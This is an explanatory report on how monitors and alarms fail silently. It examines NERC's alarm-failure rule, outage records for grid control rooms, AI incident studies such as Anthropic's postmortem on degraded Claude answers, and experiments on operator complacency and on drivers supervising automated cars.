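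The rule took more than 14 years to come into force. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2016) traces it to the 2003 blackout report, which called for better real-time tools, and to a task force that NERC formed in 2004. In 2008 the task force recommended that NERC specify and measure a minimum availability for alarm tools. An outage in 2011 that affected 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico prompted another call for dependable tools. NERC had started drafting in 2009, but it paused in 2011 to work on other standards and resumed in 2015. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator, approved both standards in September 2016, and they took effect on April 1, 2018, after an 18-month lead time.

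The final rule requires a notification, but not the availability measurement that the task force wanted. That measurement would have shown how often alarm systems fail and whether they were becoming more reliable.

R4 requires the notification to go to the operators, so a page to the IT department, like the ones at FirstEnergy, would not satisfy it. The rule sets no deadline for the notification and doesn't specify whether it should make a sound or what the operators should do next. A company can offer operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications as evidence of compliance, and R4 does not require it to test the alarm monitor. Having a monitor that fails to notify anyone is a "high" severity violation, and having no monitor is a "severe" one.

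An earlier draft of the requirement called for an *independent* alarm process monitor. The drafting team removed the word "independent" after several companies asked what it meant, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015). The monitor may now run inside the same energy management system as the alarms, so companies can use equipment they already have. The accompanying explanation says the monitor must not fail together with the alarm processor, and gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples. However, this safeguard, which matters most, appears only in the explanation. A monitor on the same server as the alarm program could keep running if the program froze but stop if the whole server failed.

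The drafters also weakened the rules on stale data. The first draft of IRO-018-1 contained separate requirements to show operators the quality of real-time data and of the analysis based on it. Some companies objected that these indications could distract operators, and that proving compliance for every data point would be a burden. The drafters replaced the separate requirements with one that each company have a procedure that includes criteria for data quality, a way to indicate that quality to operators, and steps to deal with problems. They also moved a list of criteria, including data not updated within a set time, from the requirement to the guidance. They did not want companies to overload operators with an alarm for every bad reading.

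The concern about overload was reasonable, since a grid control room receives thousands of readings and many brief dropouts don't matter. But the screen can indicate a stale value without sounding an alarm, for example by changing the value's color, which the guidance mentions as one option. Under the final wording, each company decides how old a reading may be before it is marked.

Ontario's grid operator objected to the standards as a whole. It argued that monitoring was a basic capability, which NERC should check when certifying an organization and periodically afterward. The drafters replied that a standard would hold companies accountable in daily operation as well.

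Each requirement has a risk rating, which helps determine the penalty for violating it. NERC had rated all of them "medium", meaning that a violation is unlikely to lead to instability or cascading failures. In its *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016), FERC ordered NERC to raise the rating of the data-quality requirements to "high". FERC pointed out that the blackout report had named poor real-time diagnostic support among the causes. It also said that rating monitoring as high-risk was inconsistent with rating the accuracy of the underlying data as medium.

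The alarm-failure requirement, R4, kept its medium rating, which is hard to reconcile with the blackout. NERC argued in its petition that the new requirements were not directly connected to the blackout report's conclusions. Yet in its 2004 account, NERC had listed the lack of alarm-failure detection first among the causes. FERC's reasons for raising the other ratings apply at least as well to R4.

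Other rules fill some of the gaps. Reliability coordinators and transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, so a lapse like MISO's idle state estimator would now be a violation. When FERC approved R4, another standard already required companies to tell their coordinator and affected neighbors about unplanned monitoring outages of 30 minutes or more. Had that standard applied in 2003, FirstEnergy would have had to warn MISO and AEP at 14:44, but only if it had known by then that its alarms had failed.

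Both standards remain in place, in versions with the higher data-quality ratings. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists IRO-018-1(i) as mandatory for 12 US reliability coordinators and estimates the paperwork at 34 hours a year for each. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* includes both. The August draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) includes no project to revise either standard, and Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) lists no successor among the standards due to take effect.

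None of these documents measures whether R4 has helped. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) summarizes the closest thing to an evaluation, a review in which staff from FERC, NERC and its regional bodies visited nine control rooms. The reviewers collected good practices and asked how companies identify stale data and which alarms they use for it, but they did not compare operators' responses before and after the rule. Counts of monitoring outages exist, but they do not show how quickly operators learned of the outages.

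### Comparing the designs

The table applies the four design questions to each of these practices.

| Design | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed track circuit | Current no longer reaches the relay | Train driver, through the signal | As soon as the relay opens | Stop |
| 4–20 mA loop with NE 43 | Current outside the valid range | Control system | Set by the plant | Set by the plant |
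| Fire-alarm trouble signal | Broken wiring or lost power | People near the panel, often also a remote station | 200 seconds for wiring | Repair, with evacuation or a fire watch in long outages |
| Medical technical alarm | Fault that the equipment detects | Clinical staff | Depends on the device | Respond according to priority |
| NE 107 status | Sensor's self-diagnosis | Operator gets the category, maintenance staff the details | Set by the plant | Depends on the category |
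| Satellite navigation (APV-I) | Protection level above the alert limit, or a detected signal fault | Pilot | 10 seconds | Stop using the guidance |
| Data quality codes | Failed or overdue update | Any program that reads the value | Set by the installer | None |
| Prometheus's always-firing alert | Expected notification missing | Engineer on call | Set by the installer | None |
| TOP-010-1, R4 | Alarm processor failure | System operators | None | None |

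Deadlines are strictest where engineers know how fast harm can develop. An aircraft near the ground has seconds, while a building with a broken alarm wire is in danger only if a fire also starts. R4 sets no deadline, which is harder to justify because grid rules already set 30-minute limits for other tasks. An operator who learns of an alarm failure after 25 minutes has little of that time left, so a limit of a few minutes would fit the existing rules better.

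Required actions are clearest where one response is safe in almost every case, such as stopping a train. Grid operators have no such response, but a rule could still require a fallback routine, much as the fire code requires a patrol. When an alarm processor fails, operators might have to scan manually and call neighboring grid operators, as NERC thought FirstEnergy's operators could have done.

Nearly all these designs deal with monitors that have stopped or data that have gone stale. Satellite navigation goes furthest in detecting a system that still runs but produces wrong results, because the known positions of its ground stations always provide an immediate reference, which a sepsis monitor lacks.

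## Records of how often monitors fail in service

NERC's alarm rule requires grid companies to tell operators when an alarm processor fails, but not to count the failures. The closest substitute for a count is NERC's record of longer outages of energy management systems, the control-room software that includes the alarms. For AI systems, the evidence comes from incident collections and accounts of particular failures.

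### Outages in grid control rooms

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 231 reportable outages of more than 30 minutes between 2020 and 2024, or about 46 a year. The average outage, partial or complete, lasted 77 minutes. NERC puts the systems' availability over those five years at 99.992%, which amounts to about 42 minutes of downtime per system per year.

In 2024 there were 42 outages, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was downward. In 27 of them, a company completely lost the ability to monitor or control its part of the grid. Another ten involved the state estimator or contingency analysis, the tools that failed at MISO in 2003. The main reason was again that companies depend on their neighbors to tell them what has changed, and they depend on them more now that their computer models cover more of their neighbors' equipment. None of the outages cut off customers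 or caused the loss of a power plant or line.

Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, reviewed five losses of control-room systems in 2025. The losses lasted about 79 minutes on average, close to the earlier figure for North America, but five events are too few to show a trend.

These counts depend on what companies have to report. Under a standard that took effect in April 2019, they must report a complete loss of monitoring or control that lasts at least 30 continuous minutes at a staffed control center. They report partial losses through a separate, voluntary program. NERC warned in an earlier analysis that the 2019 wording might change whether companies thought they needed to report partial losses, so some of the later decline could reflect less reporting.

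A repeat of FirstEnergy's failure might not count as a complete loss, because its system kept collecting valid measurements after the alarms stopped. Texas RE sorts outages into five types, including lost links to other control centers and lost substation terminals, but has no separate type for lost alarms. It would be hard to work out from such records how often alarm processors fail.

The counts also leave out failures that nobody noticed, because companies can't report them. A single silent failure lasting a week would add as much downtime as 131 average outages, more than half of the five-year total. The 99.992% figure is therefore best read as the availability of these systems excluding short outages and undiscovered ones.

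Operators lose individual measurements far more often than they lose a whole system. In Texas, about 96% of the grid's remote measurements were available in 2025, as were 92.4% of those the state estimator most needed. The estimator still produced a solution more than 99.98% of the time because it can fill gaps from other readings, but a solution can be wrong, as MISO's was in 2003. The number of missing measurements supports the standard drafters' concern about overloading operators with alarms.

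### How control rooms lost sight of the grid

NERC publishes anonymous accounts of some outages so that other companies can learn from them. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes an outage that began with a failed GPS clock. The company's control system took its time from GPS, and the failed clock had not been replaced, which left the network without a backup. A "NODE OFFLINE" alarm led staff to confirm the clock failure, and on the third day they installed a new one. Workstations then began to show different times. On the fourth day, staff forced the servers to use the new clock, and the company lost its monitoring and control connections.

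The new clock was 1,024 weeks behind, or almost 20 years. The traditional GPS signal numbers its weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then starts again, so a clock that miscounts the restarts can show the right weekday and time of day but the wrong date. Staff disconnected the clock and reconfigured the servers to restore service. The company's servers now get the time from one another and from network switches, and the company plans to install four new GPS clocks. Dajewski advises checking both the date and the time after any change to a clock.

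The dead clock triggered an alarm, but the clock with the wrong time did not, because it was online and supplying a time in the normal format. The same kind of error could also defeat a check for stale data. If a computer's clock is 20 years slow, every new reading appears to come from the future, so a rule that looks only for readings older than a minute will never find one.

A second group of outages occurred at companies that ran their software in one control center while the operators worked in another. When the link between the two failed, the operators lost both monitoring and control. NERC lists causes as ordinary as an expired software license for the encrypted connection. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) summarizes three cases:

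- Maintenance on a backup power supply caused a firewall outage. The encrypted connection stayed active, but an addressing problem stopped data from passing through it.
- A connection failed for unknown reasons, and two communication servers each took over as the primary one. Their databases no longer matched, and the company had to restart the whole system.
- A leased line deteriorated until it carried traffic in only one direction. The servers appeared healthy but were not transmitting data.

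In the first and third cases, a check that the connection or server was up would have passed. A heartbeat could also have passed if it traveled in the direction that still worked. The recommended changes include stronger heartbeats, direct connections during maintenance, and operators stationed beside the servers. PJM (2023) drew a similar lesson from the partial failure of a pair of network switches, and advised companies to have firewalls continuously check that they can reach devices beyond the nearest switch and to test backup equipment when the system is already partly broken.

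Frozen servers can also appear to be working normally. NERC (2022) describes a company whose servers deadlocked, meaning that processes were stuck waiting for one another. Processor, memory, disk and network use all stayed within their limits, and the automatic switch to standby servers did not trigger, so staff switched by hand. The company also suspended all other work on its critical systems to avoid making the problem worse. Nineteen years earlier, FirstEnergy's frozen alarm program had passed its startup checks.

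These accounts explain what broke and what the company changed, but they seldom record how the operators found out. NERC's *Control Network Communication Path* (2015) is an exception. Technicians were changing a server's settings, having already made the same change to an identical server without trouble, when a system operator reported that the control system's heartbeat had "flat-lined". Network traffic had crowded out the connection between the operators' workstations and the servers. The technicians stopped all work and switched back to the other data center. A flat heartbeat always means something is wrong, unlike the flat lines on FirstEnergy's power-flow charts, which could have had a harmless cause.

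### A collection of AI incidents

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure silent failure in AI services. Bajaj, an independent researcher, collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company accounts and the press, and labelled each by the type of failure and how it came to light. An "immediate" failure set off an alert within minutes, and a "delayed" one came to light within hours or days. A "silent" failure set off no alert, and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36, or 53%, as silent.

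| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Integration, such as manipulated prompts or outdated documents | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Evaluation, in which the tests or monitoring were themselves at fault | 5 | 5 | 30 days |
| Model drift, in which the model's behavior changed unannounced | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
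| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |

The 53% share of silent incidents depends partly on five evaluation failures, which were silent by definition because that category consists of failures in the equipment that should have raised the alert. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj also added 14 invented incidents, composites of patterns seen in companies, and treated the similar result (52% of all 50) as a sign that the finding was robust. Since Bajaj made up these incidents, they can't confirm the original count.

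The labels are uncertain too. Under one of the paper's definitions, silent failures come to light after weeks or months. If more than half of the incidents had taken that long, the median time to detection would be weeks, but Bajaj reports three days. The label seems to have depended on how people discovered a failure, not how long it took. A second person labeled the type of failure in 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj every time, but nobody checked the judgments about which failures were silent.

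Many of the incidents did not involve a monitor. In one, a New York lawyer filed a brief with six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and there was no system to check the citations. This differs from a citation checker that has stopped working, because an operator who knows there is no checker has no reason to rely on a lack of alerts. In another incident, an airline's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, and nothing compared its answers with the real policy.

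Bajaj chose incidents with documented harm, mostly ones serious enough to reach a court, a regulator or the news. A failure that set off an alert and was fixed in ten minutes would rarely qualify, which raises the silent share, but a failure that nobody has discovered can't appear either, which lowers it. There is no way to tell which effect is larger, so the figure does not estimate how often AI systems fail silently. The contrast between types is more believable, despite the small numbers, because an overloaded server returns errors that ordinary software can count, while a wrong answer looks like any other answer.

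### Ten inert mechanisms in one system

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) closely examined a single system they had built themselves, SuperLocalMemory, which stores information for AI agents to use in later sessions. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, they report finding ten mechanisms that were correctly written and connected to the running system but had no effect or could not be observed. None produced an error or a log entry.

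One of the ten was a monitor that inferred whether a component was alive from output that the monitor itself controlled, so it could not detect the component's failure. Another was an availability check that made the opposite error and rejected a working database.

The clearest example is a component that was supposed to learn which search methods found useful memories. It kept a success score and a failure score for each option. The code that recorded whether a memory had been useful labeled it with a different kind of identifier from the one the component used, so no feedback ever arrived. The program treated missing feedback as a neutral result and added half a point to each score. After 5,657 uses, the two scores for each of the 459 options had risen by exactly the same amount, and the component had learned nothing. Any later feedback would also have changed its estimates less, because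 it counted each neutral result as evidence for its starting estimate.

An activity counter would have made this component look busy and healthy. Its search results also looked plausible, because choosing among the methods roughly evenly still returns relevant memories. To catch the fault, the developers wrote a check for whether any estimate had changed after a given number of uses. When they tested the repair, no estimate changed in 120 searches with mismatched identifiers, but the estimate for every option in use changed with matching ones. In a third test they withheld the feedback, and the component correctly recorded nothing.

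The developers found these faults while auditing their own published claims, two of which they withdrew. The ten mechanisms were listed because they were silent, so the list cannot be used to estimate the rate of silent failure. It also covers only one product, examined by people who knew its code. It is useful mainly as a set of faults that heartbeats and error logs would miss. These faults produced no error signal, whereas in Wu's study of an AI assistant, error signals often existed but failed to reach a person.

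### Monitors that ran but did the job badly

The best-known case of a medical monitor that performs poorly is the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers published a large test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

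The Michigan team's main measure was the probability that Epic's sepsis model would score a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic objected that the study did not reflect the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

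Only a comparison with the outcomes could reveal the model's poor performance, as with any lack of competence. The researchers could not tell whether the model had got worse or had performed poorly at Michigan from the start, because Michigan had no earlier measurement of its own.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the same hospital switched the model off in April 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients and set off spurious alerts. The model's decline was easy to notice because it produced more alerts. If the new patients had lowered the scores instead, there would have been fewer alerts, and staff might have taken that as good news.

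Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records first. That addresses the difference between hospitals, but each hospital still has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, and to choose the comparison carefully. Kamran and colleagues (2024) later studied the original model at Michigan and found that it did no better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test that suggests the doctors already suspected an infection. Much of the model's apparent skill came from the doctors' own actions, so, like the position alarm on the *Royal Majesty*, it was partly repeating information from the source it was meant to check.

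Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a detailed account of a similar problem in its own quality checks, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Here the monitor was a set of tests that Anthropic ran on Claude, and the operators were its engineers. Three separate bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse:

1. From August 5, the system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at first. A routine change on August 29 sent more requests the wrong way, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.
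2. From August 25, a faulty server setting occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to questions asked in English.
3. Also from August 25, a software update exposed a hidden fault in the program that prepared the model for Google's chips, and the model sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

Users noticed the decline in Claude's answers before Anthropic did. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaint. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem. The decline came from three overlapping bugs that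 produced different symptoms on different equipment, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

The first bug shows how an average can hide a failure. A test that sampled all traffic in early August would have found fewer than one request in a hundred affected, too few to stand out from ordinary variation. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so the bug harmed the same people repeatedly, which gave them much better evidence of it than the average provided.

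Anthropic rolled back the faulty changes and corrected the routing. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release, and said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. This was Anthropic's account of its own failure, so outsiders can't verify the percentages. But it was unflattering, and its dates show how long each bug lasted before Anthropic acted. Anthropic fixed the first bug about a month after it began.

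### Who noticed the failure

Service records don't give an overall rate at which monitors report their own failures. In Bajaj's collection, monitors reported at most 17 of their 36 failures, and probably fewer, because people may also have discovered some of the "delayed" failures. People also caught most of the silent failures in Wu's AI assistant. None of the ten mechanisms in SuperLocalMemory reported its own fault. These findings can't be combined because all three studies looked for failures that software had missed.

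The individual cases still fall into three groups, with detection delays growing from minutes in the first to weeks or longer in the third. When a component or connection stopped completely, equipment often produced some signal, such as the dead GPS clock's alarm or the flat heartbeat in 2015. When part of a system froze or a connection half worked, the usual health checks often passed. When a monitor kept running but gave poor answers, people outside it found the problem, and they needed either the true outcomes, as at Michigan, or direct experience of the bad answers, as Claude's users had.

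Better records would take little effort to keep. For each outage, a company could write down when the monitor failed, when the first signal of the failure appeared, who received it, and when the operators knew. Such a record for FirstEnergy would show 88 minutes of misleading silence between the alarm failure and an operator's report of it. An average outage length does not show how much of an outage passes before operators know about it. If NERC collected these times with its existing outage reports, it could measure whether its alarm rule works.

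## Experiments on people when a failure is not announced

Service records rarely show how long operators took to notice that a monitor had failed. In an experiment, researchers choose when the failure begins, so they can easily measure the delay. They usually give volunteers a flight simulation, an inspection task or a simulated car, and let the automation fail without telling them.

### Bainbridge's argument

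*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument that operators are likely to miss silent failures. It mainly concerns industrial plants where computers handle routine control and operators step in only when something goes wrong. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect rare faults. But somebody must then notice if the alarm system stops working, and operators do not closely monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time.

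A common way to hold operators' attention was to make them keep a log. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Twelve years later, the *Royal Majesty*'s officers copied coordinates from a failed receiver more than 30 times.

Checking an automated system is hard even for an attentive operator. Companies usually automate a job because a computer does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the computer's work. If the computer weighs more factors than anyone can follow, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. On the invented hospital ward, a nurse would have to recalculate every patient's risk every five minutes to check the sepsis monitor properly.

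Automation can also hide a fault in the process it controls. For example, a controller may keep a tank's level steady by opening the inlet valve further as a leak grows. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, then drops. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that operators who must notice a rare event quickly need artificial help, if necessary "alarms on alarms". But a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them.

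Operators also need time after they notice a failure to understand what the process is doing. People who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has relied on a monitor has to get that understanding after the monitor fails, possibly during an emergency.

Bainbridge drew on earlier research and industrial practice, but did not measure how many failures operators miss.

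### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Each miss was a small silent failure because the monitor did not react when something went wrong.

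Parasuraman and colleagues varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching malfunctions the routine missed than those with changing reliability. The researchers attributed this to *complacency*, a tendency to check automation too little because it seems to be working.

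When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected the misses very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed. The malfunctions were therefore visible to anyone who looked, and the participants with three tasks had presumably been looking elsewhere. This qualifies Bainbridge's argument only slightly, because the sessions lasted just half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive, and the malfunctions came far more often than in a real plant. An organization could also assign somebody only to watch the automated monitor, but the automation would then save little labor.

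The 1993 paper presents its results as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. A 1989 US Federal Aviation Administration report, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had compared people's monitoring with and without a computer aid but had not established such an effect.

Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The review also covered automation bias, the tendency to give an automated aid's advice too much weight. This bias leads to errors of omission, in which people rely on the aid too much and fail to act because it did not prompt them, and errors of commission, in which they comply too readily and follow wrong advice. Neither training nor instructions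 prevented automation bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. A reminder that the alarms sometimes fail, which FirstEnergy's operators already knew about theirs, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Changing the work itself seems more promising. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, people monitored the automation better when the division of tasks between person and computer changed during the session, whether a model or the person's own performance determined the changes. Bainbridge had also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A grid operator could similarly check the main lines without the alarms for ten minutes. This might also reveal a dead alarm system, if the operator found a line out of service that had never raised an alarm.

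Bainbridge rejected the idea of making a monitor less consistent on purpose to keep people alert, because operators who see a computer fail more often will stop trusting it. That was before the 1993 result, which might seem to support the idea.

### Drivers whose cars stop steering or braking

Most recent experiments on silent failure involve cars that steer or control their speed while the driver supervises. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 regular drivers, with an average of 22 years' experience, in a University of Leeds simulator that moves like a real car. Each driver made two motorway trips of about 12 minutes at 70 miles per hour, and the automation failed six times on each trip. At each failure, the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, the car began to drift, and a dashboard icon changed, with no sound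 or request to take over.

On one trip the drivers only had to watch the road and read words aloud from roadside signs. On the other they also played a game on a touchscreen in the center console, in which they had to find upward-pointing arrows in a grid. They eventually noticed all 360 failures. They took over after an average of about 1.5 seconds when they were only watching the road and 2.2 seconds when they were also playing the game. (The paper's text attaches these two averages to the wrong conditions, but it states plainly that the game made drivers slower.)

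The difference of 0.7 seconds affected whether cars stayed in their lane. The center of the car crossed into another lane in 50 of the 356 failures with usable data, and 35 of those 50 happened during the game, which is roughly one failure in five with the game and one in twelve without it. When drivers were playing, about a third of their fixations in the ten seconds before a failure were on the road, compared with three-quarters when they were not.

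Drivers responded after 1.5 seconds on curves and 2.4 seconds on straight stretches, probably because a car that stops steering on a curve visibly stops following the road. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied this effect more systematically in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty staff and students at Leeds supervised a simulated car on a bend, in 192 trials of 15 seconds each. The steering went slightly wrong at some point in every trial. The researchers described each failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing, which ranged from 2.2 seconds to almost 20.

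Drivers waited about 0.64 seconds longer to take over for every extra second they had before the car reached the edge. On the fitted line, they responded after about 1.1 seconds to the fastest drift and 5.8 seconds to one that would have taken 9.6 seconds to reach the edge. Slow failures left a larger safety margin, but drivers took longer to notice them and their response times varied more. Listening for target letters in a stream of speech reduced the margin by about a tenth of a second, even though it did not take drivers' eyes off the road.

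The drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but Mole and colleagues consider this a best case, because there was no traffic and the failures were predictable. They used their results to simulate other drivers and roads. When a failure gave the driver two seconds to respond, the model predicted that undistracted drivers would leave the lane 1.3% of the time and distracted drivers 4.4% of the time. Earlier research suggests that surprise adds about a second to a driver's response time. When the simulation included that extra second, more than 75% of failures on typical bends of a rural road and a motorway led to a lane exit.

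Drivers may also respond late because they expect the automation to act. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin, 2019) compared ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, with adaptive cruise control, which also slows down for the car ahead. When the adaptive system failed silently and the car ahead braked, drivers braked later than they did with ordinary cruise control. The paper tested two explanations as mathematical models. In one, supervising a machine makes drivers less alert, so they respond more weakly to what they see. In the other, drivers expect their car to brake, so they disregard the growing image of the car ahead until it grows faster than it would if the system were braking. Both models fitted the data well, but the expectation model had the advantage of predicting average braking times with the same settings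 that fitted ordinary cruise control.

If drivers do discount what they expect the automation to handle, watching the road will not always prevent a crash. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports a test-track experiment in which the car ahead swerved to reveal an obstacle in the lane, and the automation neither avoided it nor gave a warning. A third of the drivers reacted late or not at all and crashed, whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn suggests that some drivers may not have understood that they needed to act. Louw and colleagues cite another test-track result, in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it, despite detailed instructions about the system's limits.

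### Failures that look like normal operation

In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) found that the same group of drivers could respond well to one unannounced failure and miss another. They ran two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 drivers. They warned the first group that the automation might fail at any time and the second that it might switch off during a critical event.

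In the first experiment, the automation sometimes switched itself off silently as the car approached a red light. By then the car had slowed to 11 kilometers an hour and was 12 to 20 meters from the junction, so the driver had 4 to 6.5 seconds to brake. Eight of the 24 drivers ran a red light when the car drove itself throughout the trip, and ten did when it drove itself only around junctions. Four of them also ran a light when driving the whole route by hand, so some of this was ordinary carelessness.

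The automation also switched off silently when a pedestrian or a dog walked into the road. Only one driver had a collision, during a session in which the automation helped with steering but not speed. In the second experiment, drivers braked within about a second on average when a red "stop" image appeared on the screen.

The drivers who missed the red light had more time than those who braked for the stop image. But the car normally slowed down for a red light and crept towards it without stopping completely, so a car rolling slowly forward with its automation off looked much like one with its automation working. This falsely reassured drivers, and the red light did not alert them because it was part of the normal scene. Several drivers complained afterwards that they had no feedback about whether the automation was on.

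Distraction can make a much more obvious failure just as dangerous. De Winter and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which the automation failed just before a curve while drivers were working on a display inside the car. All of the drivers veered off the road.

### Seconds on the road and hours in a control room

Drivers in these experiments usually responded within a few seconds, while FirstEnergy's operators took 88 minutes to report their failed alarms. The table compares what people could perceive without the failed equipment.

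| Failure | Independent evidence | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Steering stops on a curve (Louw and colleagues) | The car visibly leaves its course | 1.5 seconds on average |
| Steering stops on a straight road (Louw and colleagues) | A slight drift | 2.4 seconds on average |
| Steering drifts very slowly on a bend (Mole and colleagues) | A gradual change of position | About 5.8 seconds |
| Automation switches off before a red light (de Winter and colleagues) | The light itself, while the car moves much as usual | A third or more of drivers ran a light |
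| Alarm program stops at FirstEnergy | Telephone calls from outside | 88 minutes |
| GPS loses its satellites on the *Royal Majesty* | Buoys, lights and water depth | Not before the ship ran aground, about 33 hours later |

When a car's automation stops controlling it, the car soon begins to go wrong in a way the driver can see and feel. An alarm system only reports, so when FirstEnergy's failed, nothing on the grid changed. Even the loss of a line produced no new signal in the control room. Apart from telephone calls, almost everything the operators knew about the lines came through the same computer system.

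The *Royal Majesty* falls between the two. Its officers could see outside, but open water looks much the same 17 miles off course, and they needed a chart and some thought to interpret a buoy or an unexpected light. The red-light experiment shows that people can miss a failure on a road too, if its consequence resembles normal operation. Operators are likely to notice a silent failure unaided when its consequence develops quickly, looks abnormal and reaches them by some route other than the failed equipment. Silent failures in most monitors of grids, patients and computer systems don't meet all three conditions, because people install these monitors to watch things they can't easily see.

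The gap between seconds and hours is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The drivers knew that failures were coming, while FirstEnergy's operators had no particular reason to expect one that afternoon. Accident reports also leave out most operators who noticed a dead alarm system in time.

### When the monitor only gets a little worse

People find it even harder to notice that a monitor has become less reliable. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far reliability must fall before people report it. Sixty participants supervised an automated aid that inspected smartphone screens for scratches. They first worked through at least 60 cases to learn how reliable it was, either 75% or 90%. In the next 100 cases, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage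 points without any announcement. Participants checked each answer and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought the aid had become worse. Each participant completed the task 12 times under different conditions.

The researchers used the responses to estimate how far reliability would have to drop for half of the participants to press the button. After 100 cases, the estimate was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. After only 20 cases, it was more than 15 points for both, which is an extrapolation because they tested no drop that large. High initial reliability made people slower to report a small decline, as the complacency research would suggest.

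The lower figure for the 75% aid overstates how sensitive people were to a decline, because it partly reflects their greater readiness to report a failure. According to the fitted curves, a typical participant had a 31% chance of pressing the button within 100 cases when the 75% aid had not changed, compared with 9% for the 90% aid.

No observer could do very well at this task. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes 10 errors in 100 cases on average, and one that has fallen to 85% makes 15. But the unchanged aid will also make 15 or more errors about 7% of the time, by chance. The participants also had unusually good evidence, since they checked every answer. A supervisor who checked one answer in ten would need 1,000 cases to check 100, and would have to remember the errors over days or weeks. For an operator to learn about a decline of a few points, a person or a machine has to count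 the errors.

### How artificial the experiments are

Failures were far more frequent in these experiments than in real work. Louw and colleagues' drivers encountered one every one to three minutes, and drivers in the Delft and Southampton study had to intervene about every three minutes. In Mole and colleagues' experiment, the steering went wrong in every trial. Louw and colleagues' drivers also responded faster with practice within a single trip, taking 2.2 seconds for the first failure of each kind and 1.6 seconds for the third, even though written instructions had warned them that the system would fail.

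The sessions were also short, and many of the participants were young. De Winter and colleagues recruited mostly engineering students, who drove for 6 or 12 minutes at a time, and Mole and colleagues' participants were between 20 and 32 years old. Trained operators know their process much better and might recognize an odd reading that a student would miss. But they have had years to get used to a monitor that works, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts too.

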